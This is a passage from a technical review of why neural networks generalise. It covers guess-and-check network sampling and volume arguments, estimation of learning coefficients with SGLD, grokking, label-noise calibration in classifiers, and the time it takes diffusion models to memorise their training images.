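| Fashion-MNIST | Base | 31.7 / 58.8 | 62.1 / 76.5 | 67.3 / 76.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Deeper | 32.4 / 53.6 | 61.5 / 72.8 | 65.6 / 71.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Wider | 33.4 / 61.2 | 62.0 / 77.5 | 68.1 / 79.6 |

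The gap narrowed in all six cases between 30 and 300 images. Between 300 and 600 it narrowed in five, but widened from 8.3 to 12.6 points for the deeper network on MNIST. With small-batch SGD, the gap widened slightly in three of the six cases over the same range. Results for gradient descent varied by several points between runs, so some of these increases may be noise.

Pakman and colleagues conclude that the optimiser's bias is essential when data are scarce and that the architecture matters more as data accumulate. The accuracy gap between gradient descent and random sampling supports this, since it shrinks in percentage points as data are added, but any two accuracies that approach 100% also approach each other. On MNIST, random sampling with the base network made 1.7 times as many errors as gradient descent with 30 images and 2.2 times as many with 600. This ratio also rose for the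 other two networks on MNIST, but it fell for all three on Fashion-MNIST. In every row, random sampling with 600 images did worse than gradient descent with 300.

The amount of data may not fully explain why the earlier studies disagree. Network size may also matter, since Yang and colleagues found a smaller advantage in wider networks. The studies also selected networks by different criteria, either perfect training accuracy or a low training loss, which requires the correct answers to be confident as well. Nobody has yet measured these volumes for networks and data sets of practical size.

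### Theorems about sampled networks

Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024), in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias*, proved a version of the volume hypothesis under the strong assumption that a small teacher network produces all the labels without noise. The learner repeatedly draws random weights for a larger student network until the student fits the training labels.

Let $\tilde p$ be the probability that a random student computes exactly the teacher's function. Guess and check must stop when it draws such a student, so on average it examines at most about $1/\tilde p$ networks. It could have drawn that list before seeing any data, so the classical argument for a finite class applies, with $1/\tilde p$ as the size of the class. For $\tilde p$ below one half, the test error is below $\epsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$ once the number of training examples exceeds

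$$\frac{\ln(1/\tilde p)+3\ln(2/\delta)}{\epsilon}.$$

The last step is to show that $\tilde p$ is not too small. Suppose there are 20 inputs, the teacher has five hidden neurons, the student has 1,000, and every weight takes one of 16 values, including zero. The student copies the teacher if five of its neurons have the same incoming weights as the teacher's, which fixes 100 weights, and if those neurons' outgoing weights also match and the other 995 outgoing weights are zero, which fixes another 1,000. The remaining 19,900 incoming weights can take any value because they feed neurons that the output ignores. So $\tilde p$ is at least $16^{-1100}$, and about 30,600 examples guarantee an error below 10% with 95% confidence. A bound that counted all 21,000 of the student's weights would require about 582,000 examples.

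The theorem also implies that, for most training sets, the share of networks that fit the data but have an error above $\epsilon$ shrinks exponentially as examples are added. But nobody knows whether suitable teachers exist for natural data. ResNet18, a standard image classifier, has a 30% test error on ImageNet. Buzaglo and colleagues calculated that their bound would match this if a teacher with an eighth of ResNet18's channels and about 241,000 weights labelled every image correctly. They point out that no network has zero test error even on MNIST, and ordinary training might fail to find such a teacher if one existed.

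Their result for deep networks requires weights to take a limited set of values, because an exact copy of the teacher has zero volume when weights vary continuously. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, removed this restriction for ReLU networks with bounded weights by letting the copied weights vary slightly and switching off the surplus neurons with negative biases, as in Nagayasu and Watanabe's bound on the free energy. For a teacher of width $w$ and depth $d$ and a student of width $W$ and depth $D$, the error is at most of order $wdWD/n$, up to logarithmic factors. If the teacher has two layers of five neurons and the student has ten layers of 100, $wdWD$ is 10,000, while the student has more than 90,000 weights.

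Madhow and Wang also allow some training labels to be wrong, although the sampled network must still fit them. If a fraction $\rho$ of the labels is wrong, the guaranteed error is roughly $W\rho$ at best, again ignoring logarithmic factors. For a student of width $W = 100$, the guarantee is therefore useless once 1% of the labels are wrong.

Both bounds get weaker as the student gets wider, but this does not mean that the error itself rises. For matrix factorisation, a simpler model that multiplies several weight matrices, *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) proves that guess and check does get worse with width, becoming inferior to gradient descent, and that it improves with depth. Peleg and Hein found the opposite effect of depth in their image classifiers, so the architecture's contribution seems to depend on the type of network and the task.

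### Whether the volume hypothesis explains anything

If most weights that fit the training data generalise well, then a random network that fits the data will probably generalise well too. This is true by definition and doesn't explain why the good solutions have more volume. Valle Pérez and colleagues made this objection in 2018 to an earlier explanation based on the volumes around good and bad solutions. Pakman and colleagues go further and call volume "either tautological or ill-defined" as a foundational explanation. Whether a set of weights generalises well also depends on the true distribution. In the experiments with seven inputs, the same random networks with the same prior did well on simple targets and badly on complex ones, so the volume hypothesis holds only for some targets.

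Both groups prefer to start from the function-space prior, which researchers can measure before choosing a target. This leaves Murfet's second question open, since answering it requires a fact about networks and another about natural data. Buzaglo and colleagues establish the fact about networks by counting redundant weights, but they assume the one about data by assuming a small teacher network.

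The volume hypothesis also includes an empirical claim, that gradient descent finds good solutions because they fill most of the volume. Peleg and Hein tested this by starting SGD from networks found by guess and check that already classified every training image correctly. Test accuracy rose in almost every case, and the networks ended up about as accurate as those SGD trained from ordinary random weights. If volume alone decided the outcome, the further training should not have helped.

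## Measurements of the learning coefficient in trained networks

Counting all the networks that fit a training set is practical only at small scale. Sampling the weights around one trained solution takes far less computation and gives an estimate of that solution's local learning coefficient λ. Researchers have applied this method to language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. However, theorists have derived exact values of λ for very few nonlinear networks, so it is hard to check whether an estimate is right.

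### The estimator

The method follows from the volume formula. Near a solution $w^*$, the volume of weights whose loss is within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum grows roughly like $\varepsilon^\lambda$. Suppose we draw weights from this neighbourhood with probability proportional to $e^{-n\beta K(w)}$. Here $K(w)$ is the extra loss compared with $w^*$, $n$ is the number of training examples, and the *inverse temperature* $\beta$ controls how strongly the draws favour low loss. The extra loss of a draw then has a probability density proportional to

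$$\varepsilon^{\lambda-1}e^{-n\beta\varepsilon},$$

which is a gamma distribution with mean $\lambda/(n\beta)$. Multiplying the average extra loss by $n\beta$ therefore gives λ.

Watanabe's 2012 paper applied this idea to a whole model. To measure a single solution, *The Local Learning Coefficient* added a penalty that holds the samples near $w^*$. The estimator is

$$\hat\lambda(w^*)=n\beta\Big(\mathbb E[L_n(w)]-L_n(w^*)\Big),\qquad w\sim p(w)\propto e^{-n\beta L_n(w)-\frac{\gamma}{2}|w-w^*|^2},$$

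where $\gamma$ is the strength of the penalty. The draws come from noisy gradient steps, a method called stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). Starting from $w^*$, each step changes the weights by

$$\Delta w=\frac{\eta}{2}\Big(-n\beta\,\nabla L_m(w)+\gamma\,(w^*-w)\Big)+\text{noise}.$$

The gradient $\nabla L_m$ comes from a batch of $m$ examples, $\eta$ is the step size, and the noise is Gaussian with variance $\eta$ in every direction. The researcher discards the early steps (the burn-in) and averages the loss over the rest.

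### Why the settings matter

Suppose the loss has curvature $h$ in some direction, so that moving a distance $u$ raises it by $hu^2/2$. The samples in that direction then have variance $1/(n\beta h+\gamma)$, and the direction adds

$$\frac12\cdot\frac{n\beta h}{n\beta h+\gamma}$$

to the estimate. The correct contribution is 1/2 for any positive curvature, but the estimate approaches this only when $n\beta h$ is much larger than $\gamma$.

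Published settings vary widely in this respect. Furman and Lau (2024), in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, tested deep linear networks with $\gamma=1$ and $\beta=1/\log n$, the value from Watanabe's theory. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) used a lower $n\beta$ and very weak localisation for small transformers. Chen and Murfet (2025), in *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients*, list much stronger localisation for experiments on Pythia-6.9B. The last two columns of the table apply the formula above to a direction with curvature 1 and one with curvature 0.001.

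| Source of the settings | $n\beta$ | $\gamma$ | Contribution at $h=1$ | Contribution at $h=0.001$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Furman and Lau, a million examples | 72,000 | 1 | 0.500 | 0.493 |
| *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* | 30 | 0.01 | 0.500 | 0.375 |
| Chen and Murfet, Pythia-6.9B | 10 | 300 | 0.016 | 0.00002 |

With the Pythia settings, a direction must have a curvature of 30 to contribute half of its correct value to the estimate. Estimates made with different settings are therefore not comparable, and an estimate from a language model may be far below λ.

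The inverse temperature also determines how much higher the sampled networks' loss is than that of $w^*$. With $n\beta=10$, an estimate of 20 means their loss is 2 nats higher on average. The estimate describes the volume at that scale of loss, so it can differ from the limit that defines λ, as in the earlier example $K(w)=w^4+0.0001\,w^2$. Watanabe's theorem guarantees an unbiased estimate in the limit of large $n$ if $\beta$ is any positive constant divided by $\log n$. Chen and Murfet explain that researchers often use a $\beta$ other than $1/\log n$ because the sampler then behaves better.

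The choice of $\gamma$ is a compromise between letting the samples cover the solution's neighbourhood and keeping them from reaching other minima. To achieve both, *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) chose a value at which small changes in $\gamma$ left the estimate unchanged. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) objects that this localising term is ad hoc and that the sampler takes many passes through the data to settle. It proposes estimating the local volume, instead of its scaling exponent, from a few samples.

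Furman and Lau consider the step size the most important setting. If it is too small, the sampler does not travel far enough and the estimate is too low. If it is too large, numerical errors inflate the estimate or make the run fail. They recommend computing how often an exact version of the algorithm would accept the proposed steps, and tuning the step size until the average acceptance rate is between 0.9 and 0.95. The burn-in should last until the loss is flat, because even a slow upward drift can mean a serious underestimate.

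Estimating the learning coefficient of larger networks requires smaller steps. For the Pythia models, Urdshals reduced the step size from 0.001 at 14 million parameters to 0.000003 at 6.9 billion. A single estimate for the largest model took about three and a half hours on one H200, a high-end data-centre chip.

### Validation on deep linear networks

Deep linear networks are the main test of the estimator because Aoyagi's formula gives their learning coefficients exactly. Furman and Lau randomly generated 545 such networks, with about a thousand to 100 million parameters and up to 40 layers. To make the networks more varied, they gave each weight matrix a 50% chance of being assigned a random, possibly reduced rank. They generated 100,000 or a million training examples from each network and started the sampler at the weights that had produced the data.

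The estimates stayed close to the theoretical values across the whole range of sizes. They were also accurate when the researchers first found a solution by training with SGD. Some runs failed because the sampler became unstable, and only 54 of the completed runs were in the largest size class.

Furman and Lau point out a gap in this comparison. The formula they used gives the coefficient of the whole model, but the estimator measures the local coefficient of one randomly chosen solution, which may be higher. Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, closed this gap with a benchmark that generates solutions with different, known local coefficients within the same deep linear network. They compared five samplers on networks of up to about 100 million parameters. The most accurate was a version of SGLD that rescales each weight's steps according to the recent size of its gradients.

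No theorem yet explains why these samplers work. Hitchcock and Hoogland show that existing guarantees for SGLD hold only if the gradient does not grow too fast far from the solution, and that deep linear networks with more than one layer violate this condition. For example, with $K=w^4$, $n\beta=30$ and a step size of 0.00005, a sample more than about 26 from the origin overshoots on its next step and lands further away. Given enough time, random noise could push a sample that far. In practice, runs that stay near the solution still measure the local volume well.

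### Nonlinear networks and language models

Furman and Lau state that their results don't establish that the estimates are accurate for nonlinear networks, and that settling the question would take new mathematics. Two years later, Kurumadani writes that general formulas for the learning coefficient of networks with one nonlinear hidden layer are still largely unknown. Kurumadani's upper bounds can be used to detect estimates that are too high, but not ones that are too low.

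Other tests check whether the estimates are consistent. In small ReLU networks, Furman and Lau found that SGLD agreed closely with a slower sampler that uses all the data at every step and corrects its numerical errors. They also rescaled two adjacent layers over eight orders of magnitude without changing the function. The theoretical quantity is unaffected by this rescaling, and the estimate also stayed the same, provided they adjusted each layer's step size by hand. Many older measures of flatness change under such rescaling.

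Urdshals treats compression experiments on language models of up to 6.9 billion parameters as a further sanity check. Such checks can show that an estimate behaves like a measure of complexity, but not that its value is correct. The strong localisation in the Pythia settings is a specific reason to doubt the value.

Estimates of the learning coefficient λ can be wrong even for a simple model where the correct value is known. Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, fitted polynomials of degree up to 1,000 to 500 examples. Polynomial regression is a regular model, so λ should be half the number of coefficients. The estimates were lower, and they fell further as the range of inputs narrowed. Lakkapragada's suggested explanation, that restricting the inputs lets different coefficients give the same function, cannot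 be right, because two different polynomials of degree $d$ agree on at most $d$ points and so never on an interval.

Nearly flat directions are a better explanation. If the inputs are spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5, the loss's curvature in the coefficient of $x^{10}$ is only about one ten-millionth. With $\gamma=1$, as in this experiment, that direction adds less than 0.0001 to the estimate instead of 0.5, even if $\beta$ is as high as 1. Above degree 499, the polynomial has more coefficients than the 500 examples can determine. The sampler may therefore have correctly measured the effective complexity at this sample size, but not the theoretical λ.

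### Grokking

In *grokking*, a network first memorises its training set and begins to predict new examples correctly only after much more training. A common test is addition modulo a prime $p$, where the network is trained on some of the $p^2$ possible sums and must predict the rest. Since the network fits the training set well before it generalises, memorising and generalising solutions must both exist with similar training loss. A Bayesian learner would give more posterior weight to the one with the smaller λ.

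*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) tested this explanation on networks with one hidden layer that squares its inputs. For $p=53$ and 1,024 hidden neurons, the researchers trained networks from 100 random seeds and used only training examples to estimate λ throughout training. Training accuracy saturated almost immediately. The estimate then rose to a peak and declined while validation accuracy climbed sharply, as expected under this explanation if the generalising solution is simpler.

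The total curvature of the loss changed in much the same way as the estimate of λ, peaking before the network generalised and then falling. The two diverged only after accuracy had levelled off, when the curvature began to rise while the estimate of λ kept falling. During the transition, therefore, λ gave little information beyond what a simpler measure of flatness would have given.

The paper's formulas do not establish that the generalising solution is simpler. For a typical generalising solution with $K$ hidden neurons, λ is $K(3p-1)/2$, because each neuron has $3p$ weights, one of which is redundant. This gives 80,896 for the network above. The formula for a memorising solution gives at most $pK/2$, or 27,136, but it treats the first layer as frozen and counts only the output weights. Taken at face value, the formulas make the memorising solution simpler. The order would reverse if the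 generalising network effectively used fewer than about a third of its neurons, and Cullen and colleagues do allow for this kind of reduction. The main support for their account is the measured decline.

They also separate the preference for one solution from the time training takes to reach it, which Watanabe's theory does not describe. Lakkapragada tried to connect the two by testing whether the change in free energy predicts how long grokking takes. Of 500 networks trained on addition modulo 53, 168 grokked. The delay varied with the change in free energy in the expected direction, but the fit was weak, so most of the variation in the delay had other causes. A second test, on 60 very small networks with several abrupt transitions each, was inconclusive because the slope of the fitted line changed sign when Lakkapragada used a different method to detect the transitions.

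### Changing the data to change the solution

Intervening on the data is a stronger test than watching one quantity change during training. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) trained transformers to decide whether a string of brackets is correctly nested. Two rules fit the training data. The *nested* rule accepts only properly nested strings, while the *equal-count* rule accepts any string with as many opening as closing brackets. The training data excluded all strings on which the rules disagree, such as "())(". Accuracy on these strings is near 1 for a network that learned the nested rule and near 0 for one that learned the equal-count rule.

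Both rules fit the training data perfectly, so a Bayesian learner's preference depends on their learning coefficients. Wang and Murfet measured how giving more weight to each training string would change the estimate of λ at each solution, a quantity they call a *susceptibility*. Across 30 trained networks, they looked for strings that affected one solution much more than the other, and found two types:

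- **Almost nested** strings would be correct except for two extra closing brackets at the end. More of these should raise λ for the nested solution and favour equal-count.
- **Almost equal** strings have two surplus brackets of either kind, and closing brackets are ahead in the running count for most of the string. More of these should raise λ for the equal-count solution and favour nesting.

Both rules reject all such strings, so both solutions still fit the data perfectly when these strings are added. Wang and Murfet trained 100 new networks on each version of the data, using ten random seeds and ten orderings.

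| Training data | Predicted change in λ | Measured change in λ | Mean accuracy on the excluded strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | none | none | 0.310 |
| With almost nested strings | higher for nested | higher for nested, almost unchanged for equal-count | 0.004 |
| With almost equal strings | higher for equal-count | lower for both, especially nested | 0.497 |

The almost nested strings changed λ as predicted, and all 100 networks learned the equal-count rule. The almost equal strings also moved training in the intended direction, but they lowered the estimated λ for nesting, whereas the prediction was that they would raise it for equal-count. Wang and Murfet suggest that the change to the data was too large for their method, which assumes infinitesimal changes. In both cases, the solution whose λ fell relative to the other's became more common.

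This is the best evidence so far that differences in λ can predict which solution gradient descent finds. It does not isolate λ as the cause, because new training strings also change the gradient from the first step, long before the network reaches either solution. Wang and Murfet acknowledge that their reasoning assumes SGD favours the same solutions as the Bayesian posterior. They cite the million-network comparison by Mingard and colleagues in support, but call the assumption a hypothesis.

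Their other main experiment used susceptibilities of individual attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between positions in a text. In a three-million-parameter language model, they changed the weight of tokens that completed a phrase repeated from earlier in the text. Giving these tokens zero weight almost entirely prevented the model from forming the heads that copy such continuations. Quadrupling the weight made the heads form earlier and often produced three of them instead of one or two. This shows that susceptibilities can identify relevant data, although under any theory we would expect a model that gets no reward for continuing repeated phrases to learn the skill poorly.

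### Whether the estimate predicts test error

Furman and Lau write that nobody knows whether the link between the learning coefficient λ and generalisation error holds outside Bayesian learning. The evidence from trained networks depends on which networks one compares.

The estimate followed validation loss closely within the grokking runs, even though it used only training data. Urdshals also reports that changes in learning rate, batch size and momentum affect the estimate as expected of a complexity measure. These findings suggest that λ can be informative when the architecture and task stay the same.

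Comparisons across architectures give worse results. Cullen and colleagues found that the final estimate grew in proportion to the network's width, although networks of every width eventually generalised. These values are also too large for the asymptotic formula to apply. With λ at 80,896 and at most 2,809 possible sums to train on, λ/n would be at least 28.8 nats, a meaningless prediction for a network that answers new sums correctly. In a preliminary experiment on sine waves, Lakkapragada found that a wide ReLU network that memorised its data had a smaller λ than a linear model that generalised.

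In Pythia language models with 160 million parameters or more, Urdshals found that the estimated λ rose smoothly during training as the models got better at predicting text. Furman and Lau saw the same pattern in deep linear networks, where each abrupt fall in training loss came with a rise in λ as the network learned a map of higher rank. This is consistent with the theory, because test error depends on the loss at the solution as well as on λ. A network that has learned more about its source may be both more complex and more accurate. A smaller λ should indicate better predictions only when the competing solutions have nearly the same expected loss, and measuring that loss requires new data.

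Other complexity measures also track generalisation better in some settings than in others. *Takeuchi's Information Criteria as Generalization Measures for DNNs Close to NTK Regime* (2026) studied a curvature-based estimate of the generalisation gap. On a reduced version of MNIST, the estimate's rank correlation with the measured gap ranged from −0.63 to 0.28 across four kinds of network. The correlation was high only for networks with many parameters per example, which the paper describes as close to the kernel regime.

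### Estimates that ignore weak patterns

λ is defined only at a local minimum of the expected loss, and the weights of a trained language model are unlikely to be at one. Chen and Murfet propose that the estimator still gives stable results because it measures the loss on a simplified version of the data, and the weights may be much closer to a minimum of that loss.

The analysis starts with a table of the probabilities that each short text $x$ precedes each continuation $y$. A singular value decomposition breaks this table into patterns called *modes*, each with a strength. In the simplest case, $x$ is always followed by $y$, and $y$ never follows anything else. The mode's strength is then the square root of the pair's probability, so a pair that occurs once in 10,000 has strength 0.01. Modes in real text are more complicated. In one mode from the Pile, a large collection of English text,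 "to" follows many different phrases, such as "in response" and "in order".

Removing all the modes below some cut-off and taking the nearest valid probability distribution gives the *effective distribution*. Here, nearest means that the KL divergence from the true distribution is as small as possible. Chen and Murfet prove that the estimator cannot distinguish the effective distribution from the true one if two assumptions hold throughout the region that the sampler visits:

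- Replacing the true distribution with the effective one changes the gradient of the expected loss by less than $A$.
- The same replacement changes the expected loss itself by less than $B$.

With a constant step size and enough data, the two estimates then differ, with high probability, by less than about

$$\frac{n\beta\,Q\,A}{\gamma/(n\beta)-M}+2n\beta B,$$

where $Q$ limits how fast the loss changes and $M$ limits its curvature. With $n\beta=10$, $\gamma=300$, $Q=10$ and $M=20$, the limit is $10A+20B$.

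The conclusion follows almost directly from the assumptions, so whether it applies to real networks depends on whether they satisfy those assumptions. Chen and Murfet argue that a network cannot learn fine distinctions before coarse ones, and that it has too little capacity to respond to many weak patterns. This is plausible, but they do not measure $A$ or $B$. The proof also assumes large batches, whereas the practical method uses small ones.

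The theorem's condition on curvature is also demanding. It requires $n\beta M$ to be smaller than $\gamma$, which for the Pythia settings means a maximum curvature below 30. Chen and Murfet found no measurements of it for large transformers, but they cite 150 for a small trained image classifier. When the condition holds, $n\beta h$ is below $\gamma$ in every direction, so the earlier formula gives each ordinary curved direction a contribution of less than 1/4 instead of 1/2. For a regular model, the theorem therefore applies only when the estimate is less than half of the true λ.

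Chen and Murfet interpret $\beta$ as controlling resolution. Both terms of the bound grow with $n\beta$, so at a higher $\beta$ the two distributions must be more alike to remain indistinguishable. Raising $\beta$ therefore adds weaker modes to a measurement that includes only the strong ones at low $\beta$. On this interpretation, estimates at different values of $\beta$ correspond to different approximations to the same data.

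An effective distribution can be a poor match for the true one, because patterns that are individually weak may together make up much of the data. Suppose half of a source consists of 10,000 equally common contexts, each with its own unique next word. A coarser source has the same contexts, but picks the next word uniformly at random from those 10,000 words. A network that treats all these contexts alike has the same expected loss and gradient on both sources. If the sampled weights also treat them alike, the estimates of λ will agree, apart from sampling noise. But the KL divergence from the true source to the coarser one is half of $\log 10{,}000$, or 4.6 nats. So a stable estimate of λ is not evidence that a network has learned the true distribution.

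## Image models tested against the distribution they were trained on

Examining a network's output is a more direct test of what it has learned. With photographs there is no true distribution to compare the output with, so researchers add a known pattern to the labels and look for it in the predictions, train two networks on different photographs and compare the networks, or search generated images for copies of training images.

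### Classifiers that reproduce label noise

Nakkiran and Bansal (2020), in *Distributional Generalization*, trained a network to sort CIFAR-10 images into animals and objects after relabelling 30% of the cats as objects. The labels did not identify which animals were cats. They trained the network until it fitted every label, including the wrong ones. On new images, it classified roughly 30% of the cats as objects and classified the other animals almost normally. Only 3% of all the labels were wrong, so one might have expected a small error spread over every class.

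The network did not minimise its test error. Calling every cat an animal would do that, because 70% of cats keep the label "animal", and it would disagree with the noisy label on 30% of new cats. A classifier that calls a random 30% of cats objects disagrees on $0.3\times0.7+0.7\times0.3$, or 42%, but it labels the same share of cats "object" as the true distribution, which here includes the label noise. In the terms used for linear models, this overfitting is tempered, not benign.

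Nakkiran and Bansal propose a general rule, which they call *feature calibration*. Let $L(x)$ be any way of sorting images into groups, such as the ten CIFAR-10 classes. Suppose that the same kind of network, trained on the same number of images labelled with their groups, would learn to predict the group with an error of at most $\varepsilon$. Then for a network $f$ that fits its training labels $y$ perfectly, the conjecture is that

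$$(L(x),f(x))\ \approx_\varepsilon\ (L(x),y)$$

on new images. The symbol means that the two distributions give any event probabilities that differ by at most $\varepsilon$.

The rule can hold even when many individual predictions are wrong. AlexNet, an early image classifier, picks the correct class from ImageNet's 1,000 only 56.5% of the time, but it separates dogs from everything else with 98.4% accuracy. Terriers make up 22.4% of the dog images, and AlexNet labels 20.9% of the dog images as terriers, although it often picks the wrong dogs. Nakkiran and Bansal found similar matches in kernel methods and decision trees.

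They prove the conjecture for a much simpler method, which gives each new image the label of the most similar training image. If this method can tell cats from other animals, the training image nearest to a new cat is usually a cat, and about 30% of training cats are labelled "object". The proof also requires that the nearest neighbours of new images be spread over the training distribution, not concentrated on a few images. It does not cover neural networks, though they may predict in a similarly local way.

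The exceptions are consistent with this explanation. A fully connected network, which has trouble distinguishing cats from dogs, also mislabelled images that were not of cats. A network whose training stopped early did not label 30% of the cats as objects even in the training set, so it could not reproduce that rate on new images. Ensembles that use the majority label from many networks are also exceptions. If 101 networks each label a cat as an object with an independent probability of 30%, the majority label is almost always "animal". Nakkiran and Bansal acknowledge that they cannot specify exactly which classifiers and distributions the conjecture covers.

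### Why the best-fitting diffusion model copies

Most image generators are *diffusion models*, which turn random noise into an image by removing the noise step by step. Training adds Gaussian noise of strength $\sigma$ to a clean image $x$ to get $u=x+\sigma z$, and penalises the squared error of the network's estimate of $x$ from $u$. The estimate with the lowest expected error is the average of all clean images that could have produced $u$, weighted by how probable each one is given $u$. A network that gave this average for the true distribution at every noise level could generate new samples from that distribution by starting from pure noise and moving towards its current estimate as $\sigma$ shrinks.

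In practice, training averages over $n$ images $x_1,\dots,x_n$. Dodson, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Two Calm Ends and the Wild Middle*, give the exact minimiser of the loss in that case:

$$m_\sigma(u)=\sum_{i=1}^n w_i\,x_i,\qquad w_i=\frac{e^{-|u-x_i|^2/2\sigma^2}}{\sum_j e^{-|u-x_j|^2/2\sigma^2}}.$$

Suppose each "image" is a single number and the training set contains only −1 and 1. The formula then simplifies to $\tanh(u/\sigma^2)$. For a noisy value $u = 0.1$, it gives 0.10 when $\sigma=1$, 0.80 when $\sigma=0.3$, and almost exactly 1 when $\sigma=0.1$. Generation therefore ends at −1 or 1, even if the true distribution covers everything in between. With photographs, the exact minimiser also matches the empirical distribution, so generation ends at one of the training images.

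A classifier can fit all its training labels and still predict well, because those labels do not determine its output on other images. The denoising loss has only one minimiser, because Gaussian noise can in principle turn any training image into any noisy image $u$, so the loss constrains the model's output at every $u$. Inductive bias therefore cannot help by choosing among perfect fits, and a diffusion model generalises only if something keeps training from reaching the minimum.

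### Capacity, optimisation and architecture

*Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* (Marion and Wu, 2026) sorts the proposed explanations into three families. One is limited capacity, meaning that a network with too few weights to represent the exact minimiser for a large training set has to learn something smoother. Several studies found that the same network copies a small training set but generates new images when trained on a larger one.

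Another family of explanations concerns the optimiser. Training may stop before the network reaches the minimum, or the learning rate may prevent it from settling there. In a direction with curvature $h$, gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ multiplies the distance from the minimum by $1-\eta h$ at each step, so it moves away from the minimum if $h$ exceeds $2/\eta$. The exact minimiser of the denoising loss typically has high curvature. Marion and Wu cite a 2025 analysis they co-authored, which shows that a large enough learning rate prevents convergence to this minimiser.

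The remaining explanations involve the architecture. Convolutional networks share weights across the image and combine nearby pixels first. According to Mason Kamb and Surya Ganguli, such constraints determine which new images a model can generate. Explanations based on the architecture and on the optimiser are compatible, since the architecture limits the available functions and the optimiser selects among them.

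### Memorisation time grows with the dataset

Two groups independently showed in 2025 that networks large enough to copy their training images still generate new ones for much of their training. Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, trained networks with about four million weights on between 128 and 32,768 small greyscale celebrity portraits from the CelebA dataset. They counted a generated image as a copy if its distance to the nearest training image was less than a third of its distance to the second nearest. They measured quality with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the mean and covariance of features that a standard image classifier computes for generated and real images.

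Image quality levelled off after about 100,000 training steps, regardless of the number of training photographs. Copies of those photographs began to appear after about 300 steps per photograph, which is about 307,000 steps for 1,024 photographs and 2.5 million for 8,192. After quality levelled off and before copying began, the network generated good images that were not copies. At these rates, with fewer than roughly 330 photographs, copying would start before quality levelled off. Wider networks reached both points sooner, in proportion to their width.

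Favero, Sclocchi and Wyart (2025), in *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing*, found the same linear growth in networks with about half a billion weights trained on 2,048 to 16,384 CIFAR-10 images. By the end of training, the share of generated images that were copies ranged from 1% for the largest set to 100% for smaller ones. When they stopped training on the largest set just as memorisation began, none of the generated images were copies and the FID was 5.4, its lowest value in the run. Limited capacity cannot explain the absence of copies, because the same networks produced copies after further training.

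Both groups explain the linear growth with solvable models. In a kernel method trained by gradient descent, the error in a pattern with eigenvalue $\mu$ decays as $e^{-\mu\tau}$ with training time $\tau$. The eigenvalues of broad patterns, such as those common to all faces, hardly depend on the number of training images $n$. A detail found in only one training image affects the loss only on noisy versions of that image, which make up $1/n$ of the training data. The detail's eigenvalue is therefore proportional to $1/n$, so the time needed to learn it is proportional to $n$.

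Favero and colleagues prove a lower bound of this kind for a general class of kernels. At low noise levels, the bound is proportional to $n/\sigma^\nu$, where $\nu$ depends on the kernel's smoothness and is 1 for the neural tangent kernel of a ReLU network. The proof does not cover networks that learn features, but the time also grew linearly with $n$ in small networks of that type.

Bonnaire and colleagues used batches of 512 for most training sets, so copying began when each photograph had appeared about 154,000 times, whatever the size of the set. To test whether a network memorises an image simply because it has seen it often enough, they trained networks on the whole set at every step. After any given number of steps, every network had seen each of its images equally often, but larger sets still delayed copying. Favero and colleagues also report that the batch size barely changes the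 number of steps before memorisation.

Marion and Wu, however, found that doubling the batch size roughly halved the number of steps for batches of 16 to 128 images, as the repetition account predicts. They used the Adam optimiser, whereas Bonnaire and colleagues used SGD with momentum, but nobody has shown that this explains the difference. In all three studies, memorisation time grew in proportion to the size of the dataset.

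Marion and Wu conclude that the question of why large diffusion models do not copy their training images is largely resolved, because copying would take more training than is feasible. If their figure of 300 steps per image holds at larger scales, copying from a set of a billion images would take 300 billion steps. This conclusion is plausible for most of the output of such models but not all of it, since Bonnaire and colleagues cite evidence that the widely used generators Stable Diffusion and DALL·E can reproduce some of their training images.

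### Networks trained on separate images

Comparing two networks trained on separate sets of images from the same source shows how much each depends on its own sample. Nakkiran and Bansal found that two classifiers trained this way agree on new images about as often as each one is right. If each has 80% accuracy, they agree on about 80% of the images.

Diffusion models can agree much more closely. Zahra Kadkhodaie and colleagues showed in 2023 that networks trained on separate sets learn almost the same function if the sets are large enough relative to the networks. Favero and colleagues trained two large networks on separate sets of 2,048 CelebA faces and compared the images they generated from the same random noise at different points in training. Before the networks began memorising their training images, they produced nearly identical faces. Afterwards their images diverged, and each network's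 images became more like its own training set. *Information-Theoretic Scaling Laws for Generative Diffusion Training* (2026) makes the related point that when models generalise, a generated image carries little information about which model produced it.

This agreement rules out copying, because the networks have no training images in common. But both could be making the same mistakes, so it does not show that they have learned the true distribution. Favero and colleagues tested this with artificial data whose true distribution they knew. They generated the data with a random grammar, which expands one symbol into two, each of those into two more, and so on. With three levels, 16 symbols and four possible expansions of each symbol, the grammar can produce 262,144 different strings of eight symbols.

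Networks trained on 4,096 or 16,384 of these strings learned, before they began copying, to write new ones that broke the rules less than 15% of the time. A network trained on 256 strings produced valid ones only by copying. Learning all the rules of a deeper grammar, with five levels, takes about 10,000 examples. A network trained on 1,024 learned the lower levels but never the top two, so its strings were consistent locally but not as a whole. Two such networks trained on separate strings had nearly the same outputs until memorisation began, although neither had learned the top two levels. The nearly identical faces generated by networks trained on 2,048 photographs may have had the same weakness, since Favero and colleagues describe some of them as inconsistent.

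### Novelty and fidelity

Marion and Wu separate two properties that researchers often group together as "generalisation". *Novelty* means that generated images are not copies, and *fidelity* means that they follow the true distribution. Pure noise, for example, has perfect novelty but no fidelity. Marion and Wu trained networks with 3 million to 201 million weights on 2,048 to 16,384 CIFAR-10 images, and also varied the batch size and learning rate.

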